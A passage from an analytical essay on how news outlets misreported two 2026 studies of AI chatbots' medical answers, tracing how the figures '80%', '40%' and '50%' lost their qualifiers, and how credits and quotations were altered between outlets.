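"Early medical cases" is misleading in a different way. The study had 29 cases, each with early and late questions, and the 80% is a share of the early questions. "Early" therefore describes the stage of the consultation, but readers could easily take "early medical cases" to mean illnesses caught early, such as a small tumour, and "cases" to mean patients.

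Lack of space is a weak excuse for the headline, because "AI chatbots fail over 80% of early diagnosis questions" is correct and one word shorter than the original. This version still omits that a single error counted as a failure, but that detail can go in the article.

### The case for the headline

The newspaper's best defence is the hospital's own wording. In the release, the hospital didn't explain how the students marked the answers. It said only that the models failed to produce an "appropriate" differential diagnosis, and a reporter could reasonably take that to mean the models produced lists a doctor would reject. But the study also counted a list with one harmless extra condition as a failure, and most doctors would probably accept such a list.

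The distortion therefore happened in two steps. The hospital changed "not fully correct" to "not appropriate", and the headline writer changed "not appropriate" to "misdiagnose". Someone who had only the release could not have noticed the first change. But the release also said that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, which should have made anyone hesitate before writing that they misdiagnosed four cases in five.

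The term "differential diagnosis" is confusing because it sounds like a kind of diagnosis that one can get right or wrong. Even long articles did not explain it clearly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it ten days later as a process of gathering symptoms, weighing test evidence and narrowing the field to the most likely cause, and The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives the same explanation. That process is the whole path to a diagnosis, whereas the study's early questions covered only the initial list of possible causes, before any narrowing. A reader relying on the newspapers' definition would naturally take a failed differential for a wrong diagnosis.

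The lead author, Rao, also used the word "cases", writing in an email to The Register, which supersquirrel quotes, that every model had "failed on the vast majority of cases". The article appeared on 15 April, too late to have influenced the Financial Times, but it shows that the word wasn't a newspaper's invention. If each vignette had one differential question, then failing more than 80% of those questions is the same as failing at that stage in more than 80% of the cases. Rao's next sentence makes clear that she meant one stage. The headline has no such clarification, and its verb describes what happens to a patient over the whole case.

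A medical argument for the headline is that a bad list of possible diagnoses can lead to a misdiagnosis later. Peter Attia MD argues, along these lines, that a model that is right 90% of the time may be unable to produce the wider list that would catch the other 10%. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to care about the differential, but it supports the headline only if bad lists often led to wrong final answers. Rao and colleagues don't report whether the models that left the true disease off the early list were the ones that got it wrong at the end. Most bad lists can't have led to a wrong answer in this test, since every model failed more than 80% of the early questions and fewer than 40% of the final ones. More of them might in a clinic, where nobody would give the model the right test results regardless of its list.

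On balance, "misdiagnose" was an understandable error. The rest of the phrase is clumsily shortened, but that would have been harmless with an accurate verb.

### What Succi told reporters

Marc Succi, the study's senior author, gave the most accurate short description of the result. He told Healthcare Innovation that the models "failed more than 80% of the time in getting the full list" of differential diagnoses. "Full list" is much clearer than "appropriate" because readers can see that the task was to make a list and that an incomplete one didn't count. It doesn't cover the answers that failed because they contained something extra. If the press office had used Succi's words, reporters would have found it much harder to get from the release to "misdiagnose".

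Some of his other remarks go beyond the evidence. He told Healthcare Innovation that he had expected the models to be better by now and believes the weakness is built into LLMs, because they predict patterns and need as much information as possible to do so. He added that they are "not very good at getting that information". The study didn't test how well the models gather information, because they never had to do it. A built-in limit is also hard to reconcile with the improvement since the team's 2023 study.

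He told TechTarget that the final-diagnosis stage was like an "open book test", in which the model has all the information and only has to converge on an answer. The comparison explains how a model can do well at the end of a case without having reasoned its way there. He also said that there is "no room for errors" in medicine, a standard no doctor could meet. That view helps explain why a failure rate without partial credit appealed to him.

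Succi's case for keeping doctors in charge doesn't depend on the 80% figure. When Healthcare Innovation asked what would follow if LLMs were excellent at differential diagnosis, he said regulation and liability would still be unsolved problems. He said planes can more or less fly themselves, but he still wouldn't board one without a pilot. He thought the technology might be good enough in five to 20 years, but that wide use would take decades.

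He also worries that doctors who rely too heavily on AI could lose their skills, which he thinks can happen within months. For now, he is happy for LLMs to do low-risk work such as note-taking and billing. These views are not very newsworthy, but they are a better guide to what he thinks hospitals should do than the failure rate is.

### The phrase on 14 April

At Inshorts, the headline did not match the text beneath it. Kumar's two-sentence item closely follows the hospital's release, including the word "appropriate" and the claim that the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But according to the headline, chatbots misdiagnosed over 80% of early cases. The two are consistent only if the chatbots first named the wrong disease and then gave the right one, which is not what the study found.

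The item also introduced a mistake. Kumar wrote that the models failed when they had "only basic patient information such as age, gender, and symptoms". According to the release, the researchers entered those details first, then added the examination findings and laboratory results. The release doesn't state that the differential question came straight after the basic details. In the manual's cases, the model normally has the patient's full history and physical examination findings before that question, so the models had more information than Inshorts implied.

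The item ends with a link to Perplexity, an AI search engine that summarizes other websites' pages. Kumar may therefore have worked from an AI summary of the news reports. That would explain why the item combines a newspaper's verb with a press release's text, though a person with both pages open could have done the same.

In Business Standard, the phrase moved from the headline into the report itself. Rai wrote, as the study's finding, that chatbots had "misdiagnosed medical conditions" in more than 80% of early cases, and named the paper and the journal in the same sentence. Readers would have assumed that the wording was the researchers' own.

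## 14 April onward: how the figures changed between outlets

The later reports are all based on the same test, but they give very different figures. Depending on the article, chatbots name the right disease more than 90% of the time, get up to 40% of final diagnoses wrong, or are wrong 80% of the time. Some writers dropped a qualifier, such as the stage of the case a figure applied to. Others mixed measures, for instance by reporting all the models' failures alongside the best models' successes. A few added claims that the study doesn't contain.

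Two substantial reports came out on 14 April. *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, by Iraola Iribarren for the broadcaster Euronews, combined the hospital's press release with details from the paper. *Relying on AI for health advice?* (Rai, 2026), in Business Standard, seems to have used the Financial Times report as well as the release. The trade press followed, including Fierce Healthcare with *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. In India, the broadcaster NDTV also covered the study, as did the magazine The Week in *Are AI chatbots giving you the wrong diagnosis?* (2026). In Argentina, La Nación's *¿Es un chatbot tu médico?* appears to be a Spanish version of a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran in English.

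| Report | Date | Headline claim | Early stage | Final stage | Explains "differential diagnosis"? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraola Iribarren, Euronews | 14 April | AI fails at "primary patient diagnosis" over 80% of the time | Over 80% failed | About 60% to over 90% right, depending on the model | Partly | Release and paper |
| Rai, Business Standard | 14 April | 80% of early diagnoses go wrong | Over 80% of early cases "misdiagnosed" | Under 40% failed; best models over 90% right | No, never uses the term | Financial Times and release |
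| Kumar, Inshorts | 14 April | Chatbots misdiagnose over 80% of early cases | Over 80% failed | Over 90% right | No | Financial Times (headline), release (text) |
| The Register, as quoted by supersquirrel | 15 April | LLMs fail 8 in 10 early differential diagnosis cases (title of the forum post) | Over 80% failed | Leading models 91% right | Partly | Paper and an email from Rao |
| HealthDay | 16 April | LLMs perform poorly for differential diagnosis | Over 80% failed, in all models | Under 40% failed | No | Paper's abstract |
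| The Week | 18 April | 50% error risk | Over 80% failed, some models 90–100% | Under 40% failed | No | Paper |
| La Nación | 22 April | Treat chatbots with caution (no figure) | 80% wrong, no stage given | Good results, no figure | Yes, but wrongly | Washington Post |
| Becker's Hospital Review | Undated | Chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time | Over 80% failed, up to 100% in some scenarios | Under 40% failed, 9% for the best models | Yes, as a list | Paper |
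| Fierce Healthcare | Undated | Chatbots struggle with differential diagnoses | Over 80% failed | All models over 90% right | No | Release and paper |
| NDTV | Undated | Chatbots mislead in 50% of cases | Over 80% failed | 60% to over 90% right | Partly | Release, perhaps Euronews |

The last column is a judgement based on wording. "Appropriate differential diagnosis" comes from the release, as does "more than 90%" for every model, while "less than 0.40" comes from the abstract. Rai and AI Directory's summary of the Financial Times report both limit the figure above 90% to the best models. The 50% comes from a separate study. These ten reports were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each version was across the press.

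### How "80%" lost its qualifiers

On questions asking which conditions a doctor couldn't yet rule out, each model failed to give a fully correct answer more than 80% of the time. That result is too long for a headline, so it's fairer to judge the short version by whether it gives readers roughly the right idea.

Becker's Hospital Review describes the task fairly clearly. Its headline uses the vague phrase "initial diagnoses", but the article explains in its first sentence that the chatbots failed to generate an accurate list of possible diagnoses.

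Euronews calls the same result a "primary patient diagnosis" in the headline, an "early diagnosis" in the first sentence and a "differential diagnosis" in the third paragraph. "Early diagnosis" is loose but tolerable. "Primary diagnosis" is worse, because doctors normally use it for a patient's main condition. That is roughly what the final-diagnosis questions asked for, and the models did best on those, so a doctor who saw only the headline could take it to mean nearly the opposite of what the study found.

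Business Standard left out the list. Rai wrote that AI systems "failed to provide the correct diagnosis" in over 80% of early-stage cases, which treats a question with several right answers as if it had only one. The article also used "early" to mean a stage of the disease rather than a stage of the consultation. The photo caption referred to "the early stages of illness", and Rai warned that the weakness was more pronounced in early-stage illness.

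Soon after the 80% figure, Rai also gave the study's total of 16,254 responses and called them all "diagnostic". That total covers all five kinds of question, including those about treatment and general medical knowledge. If each of the 29 cases had one differential question, the 21 models, answering each three times, gave 1,827 differential responses, or about one in nine of the total. A failure rate a little above 80% would mean about 1,500 imperfect lists of possible diagnoses, not the 13,000 misdiagnoses a reader could get by multiplying Rai's two figures.

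La Nación also left out the stage. It reported that the AIs tended to jump to conclusions and "se equivocaron el 80% de las veces" (were wrong 80% of the time). Just before this, it gave the example of someone telling a chatbot about a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain and asking what to do. Readers would naturally conclude that the chatbot gives her bad advice four times out of five. The manual's questions are much more specific and come with a far longer description of the patient.

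The next paragraph partly corrects this misleading impression. Succi explains that the models did badly when they had to reason from limited, uncertain data, and the article adds that they did well later in the case. But it gives no figure for the later stage, so 80% is the only result from this study that a reader could quote.

AIFlow (2026), a site that posts short digests of technology news, dropped a qualifier when it summarised The Register's story. In the passage that supersquirrel copied, the failure rate of more than 80% applies to "early differential diagnosis". AIFlow wrote that LLMs were "getting early-stage diagnoses wrong approximately 80% of the time". The change from "more than" to "approximately" is minor and slightly favours the chatbots, since even the best model failed over 80% of these questions. The loss of "differential" matters much more, because it presents an imperfect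 list of possible diagnoses as a wrong diagnosis.

Some figures above 80% also appeared without their context. Becker's Hospital Review limited its figure of 100% to "certain scenarios". The Week said the rates were "as high as 90–100%" for some models, which reads as if a model had failed every differential question in the study. The scenarios were probably the groups into which Rao and colleagues divided the cases by the patient's age and sex. Some of those groups must have been small, and a model can easily fail every question in a small group. If a model fails 85% of such questions and its errors are independent, it has about a 44% chance of failing every question in a group of five.

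Like the press release, most reports did not mention that one wrong or missing condition was enough to fail a question. Even HealthDay, Becker's Hospital Review and Fierce Healthcare, which were otherwise careful, left this out.

An expert's opinion also lost a qualifier. Manso told Science Media Centre Spain that the message for the public must be "clear and balanced", and began with the potential benefits of LLMs. Iraola Iribarren left out "balanced", writing that Manso found a clear message for the public in the study, and quoted the warnings. The change is small, because the quotation keeps Manso's description of AI as "a promising tool".

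### Final diagnoses: up to 40% wrong or over 90% right?

One outlet can report that chatbots got over 90% of final diagnoses right and another that they failed up to 40%, and both can be correct if the first figure is for the best models and the second is for the worst.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that every model failed fewer than 40% of the final-diagnosis questions and that the best failed 9%. If each case had one final-diagnosis question, the best models named the right disease in about 26 of the 29 cases, and the weakest may have done so in only about 18.

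HealthDay and The Week gave only the upper limit on the failure rate, and The Register's passage gave only the leading models' 91% success rate. All three are accurate, but a HealthDay reader might not trust any chatbot with a set of test results, while a Register reader might trust a good one. The most useful reports gave both ends of the range. Rai did, despite problems elsewhere in the article, and so did Iraola Iribarren, who wrote that success rates ranged "from around 60% to over 90% depending on the model". Much of the Euronews article follows the hospital's release, but to Iraola Iribarren's credit, this sentence doesn't repeat the release's claim that every model was right more than 90% of the time.

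Fierce Healthcare repeated the 90% figure and applied it to "all LLMs". The article also quotes the paper and lists limitations from it, so the writer could have found the lower results, but the paper's main text doesn't give a final-diagnosis figure for each model, which made the conflict easy to miss. TechTarget, Medical Economics and Kumar at Inshorts also used the 90% figure without limiting it to the best models.

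Even where the figure is right, "90% right" and "80% failed" are awkward to compare because one counts successes and the other counts failures. Medical Economics reported both percentages and then described "the gap between those two numbers" as the gap between a search engine and a clinician. The difference between 90 and 80 is only ten points, so readers have to convert the 80% failure rate to a 20% success rate to see the much larger gap intended. The article credits the search-engine comparison to the researchers, but it appears in neither the paper nor the interview that follows.

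The 40% figure also lost its qualifiers as outlets repeated it. The abstract gives "less than 0.40", without stating how close the weakest model came to that limit. Euronews converted this to a success rate of "around 60%", a reasonable rounding. NDTV started its range at 60%, without "around". That could easily become a flat 40% error rate for chatbots in general, which would be wrong for all 21 models because each failed less often than that. The average failure rate must lie between 9% and 40%.

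NDTV calls these percentages "accuracy rates". This is normal usage, and Rai used "accuracy" the same way for the best models, but Peter Attia MD follows the paper and uses the word for the score with partial credit. A reader comparing the two articles would see accuracy start at 60% in NDTV's and about 85% in the other, and might reasonably suspect that one was wrong.

Several reports also give a cause for the fall from over 80% to under 40%. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that the chatbots "improved considerably when given more information", and NDTV wrote that accuracy improved "only" when the models had complete data. The models had moved on to a simpler question, but both reports make it sound as if they had a second try at the same one.

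### Meta, rankings and other additions

Business Standard also reported details that aren't in the paper. Rai named Meta among the developers whose models the researchers tested, but none of the 21 models came from Meta. Rai also listed GPT-4, which the researchers didn't test, though they did test GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

The mention of Meta may have been a guess based on which companies usually appear in such studies. It may also have come from a mix-up with the separate study, covered in the same La Nación article, that did include Meta AI, but nothing in Rai's report suggests this. The mistake doesn't affect the main result, but it is unfair to Meta, since readers would think its chatbot had failed a test that didn't include it.

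Rai's claim about rankings is more misleading. According to the article, the correct answer often appeared in a chatbot's reply but "was often not ranked as the most likely diagnosis". The study couldn't have found this, because the markers ignored order. A model that listed five conditions for the breathless woman and put heart failure last would have got the same mark as one that put it first.

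Rai's account also conflicts with the researchers' explanation. Rai wrote that the study "reinforced" that AI tends to produce several possibilities but struggles to prioritise the right one, whereas Rao and colleagues think that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". A doctor who believed Rai would look further down a chatbot's list for the right answer, when the researchers' explanation is a reason to worry about what is missing from it.

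Business Standard also described the findings as part of "a consistent pattern" of human doctors outperforming AI at diagnosis. Rao and colleagues didn't compare doctors with AI, and earlier research doesn't show a consistent pattern. Peter Attia MD cites a test in which GPT-4 outscored both senior physicians and doctors in training on clinical reasoning in standardised cases, though that doesn't prove that chatbots are better than doctors in a clinic.

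The Register made a similar comparison with ordinary people. In the passage that supersquirrel copied, the writer likens using a chatbot to searching for symptoms on WebMD late at night, and adds that the AI is "probably even more likely to get things wrong than you are without it". This is partly a joke, but it is also a factual claim about how patients would do without a chatbot, and the study did not test patients or other members of the public. Most people would surely struggle to list every condition a doctor should consider in a patient with chest pain.

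NDTV also reported that, according to "further analysis" in JAMA Network Open, the models often miss critical symptoms and fail to prioritise life-threatening conditions. The paper reports neither failing. The vignettes included the symptoms, and nobody recorded whether a model had overlooked one. A missed emergency also counted the same as any other missing condition. Presenting these failings as findings wrongly implies that the study measured the danger to patients.

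The Week ended its account of the results by writing that AI might give a wrong answer "but sound very sure about it". Rao and colleagues warn that marketing LLMs as diagnostic agents could give users false confidence, but they didn't measure how confident the models sounded. The Week's addition is milder than NDTV's because it used "might" and didn't attribute the sentence to the study, though readers could easily think it was a finding because it follows the results.

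La Nación's article describes both studies it covers as real-world tests in which people put questions to chatbots. This is wrong for the Mass General Brigham study, whose cases and questions both came from the manual. A reader who thinks the study was a trial with the public would draw very different lessons from the 80% figure than a critic who thinks the test was too artificial.

### Reports that named the right task

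HealthDay's report is the most accurate of the ten on the main figures. Its headline names differential diagnosis, and its text gives failure rates for both stages, so readers can compare them directly. Like the abstract, it states that the early failure rate exceeded 80% in all the models. However, it never explains what a differential diagnosis is, which may not matter to doctors but would confuse other readers.

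Healthcare Innovation and Fierce Healthcare also put the term in their headlines, which shows that it suits a headline, at least for readers who work in health care. Fierce Healthcare still overstated the final-diagnosis result for the weaker models. Becker's Hospital Review had a looser headline but a better report. It is probably the best of the ten for readers without medical training, because it explains the list, gives the full range for final diagnosis and mentions that the researchers had switched off web search.

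The longer commentary on the Peter Attia MD website explains the figures more fully than any of the ten, because it gives both accuracy and failure rates and states which of the two allows partial credit.

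## The separate study behind the 50% figure

Two Indian outlets attached a figure of 50% to the Mass General Brigham study. The Week put a "50% error risk" in its headline on 18 April. The web address of NDTV's article contains the words "mislead in 50 cases", presumably from a headline that said "50%", with the percent sign dropped. Both articles describe the hospital's study, but neither mentions 50% in its text, and Rao and colleagues report no such result.

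The figure probably comes from a different study, which *BMJ Open* published on 14 April, one day after the hospital's study. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) put health questions to five chatbots and rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. Neither Indian article cites this study, so the link is an inference from the timing and the similar percentages.

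### Questions written to invite bad answers

Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, and his co-authors chose five subjects on which misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI ten questions on each subject, or 50 per chatbot. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) gives examples including "Does 5G cause cancer?", "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?"

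Some questions were closed, often with one answer that agreed with the scientific consensus. Others were open-ended and usually called for a list, such as the best supplements for overall health. The team worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. HealthDay reported on 21 April that Tiller defended this wording by saying that people do search this way, because someone who already believes in raw milk will ask about its benefits.

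That is a good reason to test such questions, but it doesn't make them typical. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are, according to a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

Two experts in each subject rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. An answer was problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose a treatment that might not work. The experts also looked for false balance, where an answer gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, for example, chatbots often warned that these were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets, according to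 HealthDay.

### What the 49.6% contains

Of the 250 answers, 75 (30%) were somewhat problematic and 49 (19.6%) were highly problematic, for a total of 124. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the questions were open-ended, about 32% of the answers to them were highly problematic, compared with about 7% of the answers to closed questions.

Results also varied widely by subject. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance. A different mix of subjects or more closed questions would have changed the overall figure considerably, so 49.6% applies to this set of questions and not to chatbots' health advice in general.

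BMJ Group's release is mostly accurate, and its headline keeps the words "somewhat" and "highly". However, it states that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. That would be more than the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that quality did not differ significantly among the five. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, an article from the academic news site The Conversation, gives 58% as Grok's share of somewhat and highly problematic answers together, which must be right. Tiller and colleagues report that Grok's count of highly problematic answers was 2.07 standard deviations above what an even spread would produce, which works out to about 15 answers, or 30%.

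The Conversation's headline also wrongly equates "problematic" with "wrong". HealthDay describes the somewhat problematic answers as lacking full context, and an answer can lack context without containing a false statement. The University of Minnesota's CIDRAP uses a better word, "poor", in its headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

### Why 50% and 80% are not comparable

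The two studies have little in common beyond chatbots and medicine.

| | Mass General Brigham study | BMJ Open study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Stages of 29 written patient cases | 50 general health questions on misinformation-prone subjects |
| Systems | 21 models, none from Meta | 5 chatbots, including Meta AI |
| Answers marked | 16,254 | 250 |
| Markers | Medical students with an answer key | Two experts per subject, with set criteria |
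| What counted against an answer | Any missing or extra option | Potential to mislead or harm a layperson |
| Best-known result | Over 80% of differential-diagnosis questions failed | 49.6% of answers problematic |

Even the brand names that the two studies share are misleading, because most of the versions differ. Hedrih lists the versions in the BMJ Open study as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (the model behind Meta AI) and Grok 2. Only Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3 also appear in the hospital's list. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022, while the newest OpenAI model that Rao and colleagues tested was GPT-5.

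The marking differs just as much. In the example of the breathless woman, a complete list with gout added fails under the hospital study's rule. Tiller's experts might well have accepted it, since an unnecessary mention of gout is unlikely to hurt her. A list without the clot in her lung would also fail under the hospital study's rule, and Tiller's experts would probably have called it problematic.

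Conversely, a chatbot could list exactly the right conditions and then recommend a herbal remedy for them. The medical students only matched replies to the manual's options, so they would have given the reply full marks, but Tiller's experts would presumably have objected to the remedy.

The BMJ Open measure is closer to what a patient would want to know, because it is based on whether an answer could do harm. It also depends more on judgement, and "plausibly" is a low threshold. Neither measure gives the probability that a patient will receive a wrong diagnosis, which is what most people would understand by The Week's "error risk".

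### How the figure may have moved

The BMJ Open result had been in the Indian press for three days when The Week's article appeared. Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) reported it on 15 April, correctly naming the journal and institute and giving all three percentages. A headline writer at another outlet could easily have mistaken "nearly half" for a result of the JAMA Network Open study.

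The Week and NDTV shouldn't count as two independent reports of a 50% result, because one probably drew on the other or both used the same source. Both call the hospital group "Massachusetts General Brigham", although NDTV misspells the state. They also use similar sentences to describe "urgent questions about safety, accuracy" and the role of AI in healthcare.

NDTV's version is slightly easier to defend. In its web address, "mislead in 50 cases" fits Tiller's study, and the words that follow, "struggle with complex clinical diagnosis", fit the hospital's. The writer may have meant to combine the two findings, but the address ends with "study" in the singular and the article never mentions *BMJ Open*. The Week's headline attributes the 50% to a single study, and its article describes only the hospital's.

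Another small hint is The Week's warning that AI may sound very sure of a wrong answer. Rao and colleagues didn't measure this, but Tiller and colleagues reported that the chatbots they tested answered with consistent confidence and refused only two of the 250 questions. This is a common complaint about chatbots, though, so The Week could have got it elsewhere.

The 50% figure could also be an average across all five kinds of question. Rao and colleagues write that failure rates for testing, management and miscellaneous questions were between those for differential and final diagnosis, so the average could be near 50%, and someone might have calculated it from the supplementary tables. But neither article contains such an average, and the "half" widely reported that same week is a simpler explanation.

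### A fifth of all answers, or of the bad ones?

Reporters who credited the BMJ Open study correctly still had trouble with its percentages. The 30% and 19.6% are both shares of all 250 answers. Hedrih gets this right at the start of the article but later, after mentioning the problematic half, writes "Of those, 30%". Read literally, this leaves about half of the problematic answers without a rating.

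The Washington Post made a similar mistake in a story that covered both studies. The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the story on 23 April as *Is a chatbot your doctor?*. That version says that just over 50% of the answers were correct and that Tiller considered "1 in 5 of the ones that were wrong" dangerous. A fifth of the 124 problematic answers would be about 25, but the experts rated 49 as highly problematic, or two in five, so the Post made the chatbots look safer than they were. La Nación repeated the error in its Spanish translation.

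Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, erred in the other direction. In *Please don't trust your chatbot for medical advice*, published on 21 April, he wrote that nearly half the responses were "highly problematic". The true share was a fifth, about two and a half times lower. The wording was his own and did not come from a machine summary. Omitting "somewhat or" before "highly problematic" is an easy mistake to make, but it turns every answer that lacked context into one that the experts considered seriously misleading.

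Other writers made the distinction. HealthDay gave both shares and explained what each meant. Houston's (2026) Irish Times column, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, led in late June with the fifth of answers that were "highly problematic", which is probably the most useful figure for readers.

### Did both studies ask open-ended questions?

The Post's story, by Ariana Eunjung Cha, distinguishes between the two studies and their journals, and doesn't attribute the 50% figure to the hospital. However, Cha claims that in both studies people asked the chatbots both open-ended and closed questions, which is true only of the BMJ Open study. The hospital's questions were select-all-that-apply, and software sent them to 18 of the 21 models.

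Two details could have caused the confusion. The models replied in free text, so their answers looked open-ended even though the questions weren't. Rao also spoke in the hospital's release about the start of a case, which TechTarget paraphrases as the case's "open-ended beginning". The phrase refers to how little a doctor knows at that stage, not to the format of the questions.

The error matters because the format of the questions had a large effect in Tiller's study. Someone who believed the Post could conclude that chatbots failed both tests because the questions were open-ended, but in the hospital's study they failed on questions with a fixed set of right answers.

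Cha also writes that the hospital's paper gave the AI tools "failing grades", but Rao and colleagues set no pass mark, and the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The phrase would be fair for Tiller's study, where barely half the answers were acceptable.

The Australian republication made the two studies harder to tell apart. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* appears under a headline that credits only Tiller, although much of the text is about the hospital's cases. A caption says that "14 per cent of those studied" said they would not see a physician. That number comes from a third source, a survey by the West Health-Gallup Center, and not from Tiller's team, which studied chatbots and surveyed nobody. It refers to people who reported having skipped a visit because of what AI told them.

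### Marcus's case for combining the studies

Marcus cites the Post's story and adds two more studies, both from the journal *Nature Medicine*. In one, members of the public used LLMs to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, which did not beat the control group's result. In the other, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 52% of clear emergencies. (This is another possible origin for a rounded 50%, though nothing in the Indian articles points to it.)

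He argues that the four studies are converging evidence that chatbots can't be trusted, especially by amateurs. The argument has some merit, because the studies used different questions, models and markers, so a flaw in one is unlikely to explain the results of the others. All four also give reasons not to rely on a chatbot alone.

They differ on what goes wrong, though. Marcus himself notes that in the study with the public, the models did better when physicians used them, and that patients didn't know how to guide them. Better questions from the chatbot might help there, but they would have made no difference in the hospital's test, where every model received the facts of the case and still couldn't reproduce the manual's list.

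Marcus also describes the hospital's study too briefly to support much of an argument. He says it had "29 questions", but it had 29 cases with about nine questions each. He quotes only the authors' warning about unsupervised use and leaves out the models' much better results on final diagnosis, which complicate the claim that all four studies reached "essentially the same conclusion".

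## How the study came to be credited to Harvard Medical School

*AI is getting 80% of medical diagnoses wrong*, published by the news site Pulse Uganda on 7 May, credited the study to Harvard Medical School. That has some basis, since the lead author studies there, but the article did not mention Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study. A week earlier, another Boston team, with a better claim to the Harvard name, had reported in the journal *Science* that an LLM had outperformed doctors.

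### What Pulse Uganda reported

The figures make it clear which study the article is about. Pulse Uganda mentions 21 AI systems, an 80% failure rate with incomplete information, and an error rate that "dropped to 40%" once test results came in. The last figure should be "under 40%", which other outlets had begun to report imprecisely in April.

The headline applies the 80% to medical diagnoses in general, not just to the early lists. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Fail Medical Diagnosis Test 80% of the Time* has the same fault.

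Pulse Uganda's article is better than its headline, because it names differential diagnosis and gives the lower error rate for the later stage. But Pulse Uganda repeats Business Standard's mistake of placing the failures in "the early stages of illness", and it presents the study as a warning about self-diagnosis, which the researchers didn't test.

About half of the article is about Uganda. Rose Nakasi, a Ugandan researcher, leads projects that use AI to help diagnose malaria, tuberculosis and cervical cancer. A team from Makerere University and Butabika Hospital is building a system to detect signs of depression and suicide risk in languages such as Luganda and Swahili. A test of general-purpose chatbots on American teaching cases doesn't show how well these specialised tools work. Pulse Uganda doesn't claim that it does, but a reader could easily apply the 80% figure to them.

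The article names neither the journal nor any of the researchers, so a reader who wants to find the study has only "Harvard Medical School" to search for. In April, Tangermann's *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI* introduced the study by its journal and called the team just "researchers", which is less impressive but more useful to that reader.

### A quotation nobody seems to have said

Pulse Uganda also quotes a two-sentence warning from "the research team". The quotation appears in neither the paper nor the hospital's press release, but each sentence closely resembles wording in those documents.

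| Pulse Uganda's quotation | Closest original wording | Source of the original |
|---|---|---|
| "excels at identifying final diagnoses when data is complete" | "great at naming a final diagnosis once the data is complete" | Rao, in the press release |
| "struggles in early stages with limited information" | "struggle at the open-ended start of a case, when there isn't much information" | Rao, in the press release |
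| "has not yet reached a level where it can be entrusted" | "cannot yet be relied on" | The paper's summary box |
| "decision making for patients without medical professionals' intervention" | "unsupervised patient-facing clinical decision-making" | The paper's summary box |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. Someone seems to have combined a remark by Arya Rao with a sentence from the paper she wrote with 16 co-authors, reworded both, and put quotation marks around the result.

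The stiff phrasing of the second sentence may come from translation into another language and back, but a chatbot summarising the news or a journalist working from notes could also have produced it. No earlier report with the same wording has been found, so the translation theory is only a guess.

The quotation's meaning is mostly right. It refers to "AI" in general, where Rao said "these models" and the paper said "current LLMs", but it keeps the contrast between the two stages and the word "yet". It is arguably a better account of the study than the headline above it. It would have been a decent paraphrase without the quotation marks, which imply that the researchers chose these words.

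### How wrong is the credit?

Rao and colleagues list eight affiliations, with Harvard Medical School first and the MESH Incubator at Mass General Brigham second. Three others are Mass General Brigham itself and two of its hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. The rest are Harvard College, which teaches undergraduates, and medical schools in Missouri and Massachusetts.

Journals normally number affiliations in author order, so the top entry is usually the first author's and doesn't show which institution led the study. Someone who looked only at the top of the study's list would naturally credit Harvard, because Rao studies at Harvard Medical School. But Rao did this research at the incubator, which belongs to the hospital group. The group's ethics board reviewed the project, and its press office announced the results.

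The relationship between the two institutions makes the mistake easier to understand. Harvard Medical School trains students at affiliated hospitals that it doesn't own, including Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, and many of the doctors there hold Harvard teaching posts. Much of the medical research that people think of as Harvard's takes place in these hospitals, and calling this study "Harvard-affiliated" would have been correct.

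"Research done by Harvard Medical School" is therefore incomplete rather than false. It is a much smaller error than "misdiagnose" because it doesn't misstate what the study found. A fair correction would add the hospital group alongside the school.

Other outlets gave accurate affiliations without using many more words. HealthDay wrote "Arya S. Rao, from Harvard Medical School in Boston, and colleagues", which correctly ties the school to a person rather than to the whole project. The Register did the same by calling Rao a "Harvard medical student". Gadget Review described her as "from Mass General Brigham", which is also accurate because she belongs to both institutions. Fierce Healthcare gave both of her roles and put the hospital group in its headline.

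The Machine Herald (2026) gave one of the most precise credits, placing Rao and Succi at the MESH Incubator "with Harvard Medical School affiliations". The site's byline for the story names the LLM Claude Opus 4.6.

Dropping Rao's name and "and colleagues" from HealthDay's wording leaves only the school, which could explain Pulse Uganda's wording. Whether Pulse Uganda's writer saw HealthDay's item is unknown, and the paper's list of affiliations could also have led the writer to credit the school.

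Convenience may also have played a part. Iraola Iribarren (2026) had to explain to Euronews readers that Mass General Brigham is a non-profit hospital and research network in Boston, and one of the largest health systems in the United States. Reporters don't need to explain Harvard to readers in Kampala or elsewhere. Harvard's name also gives a finding more authority than an unfamiliar hospital group's would, although the quality of the test is the same under either name.

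### The other Harvard study

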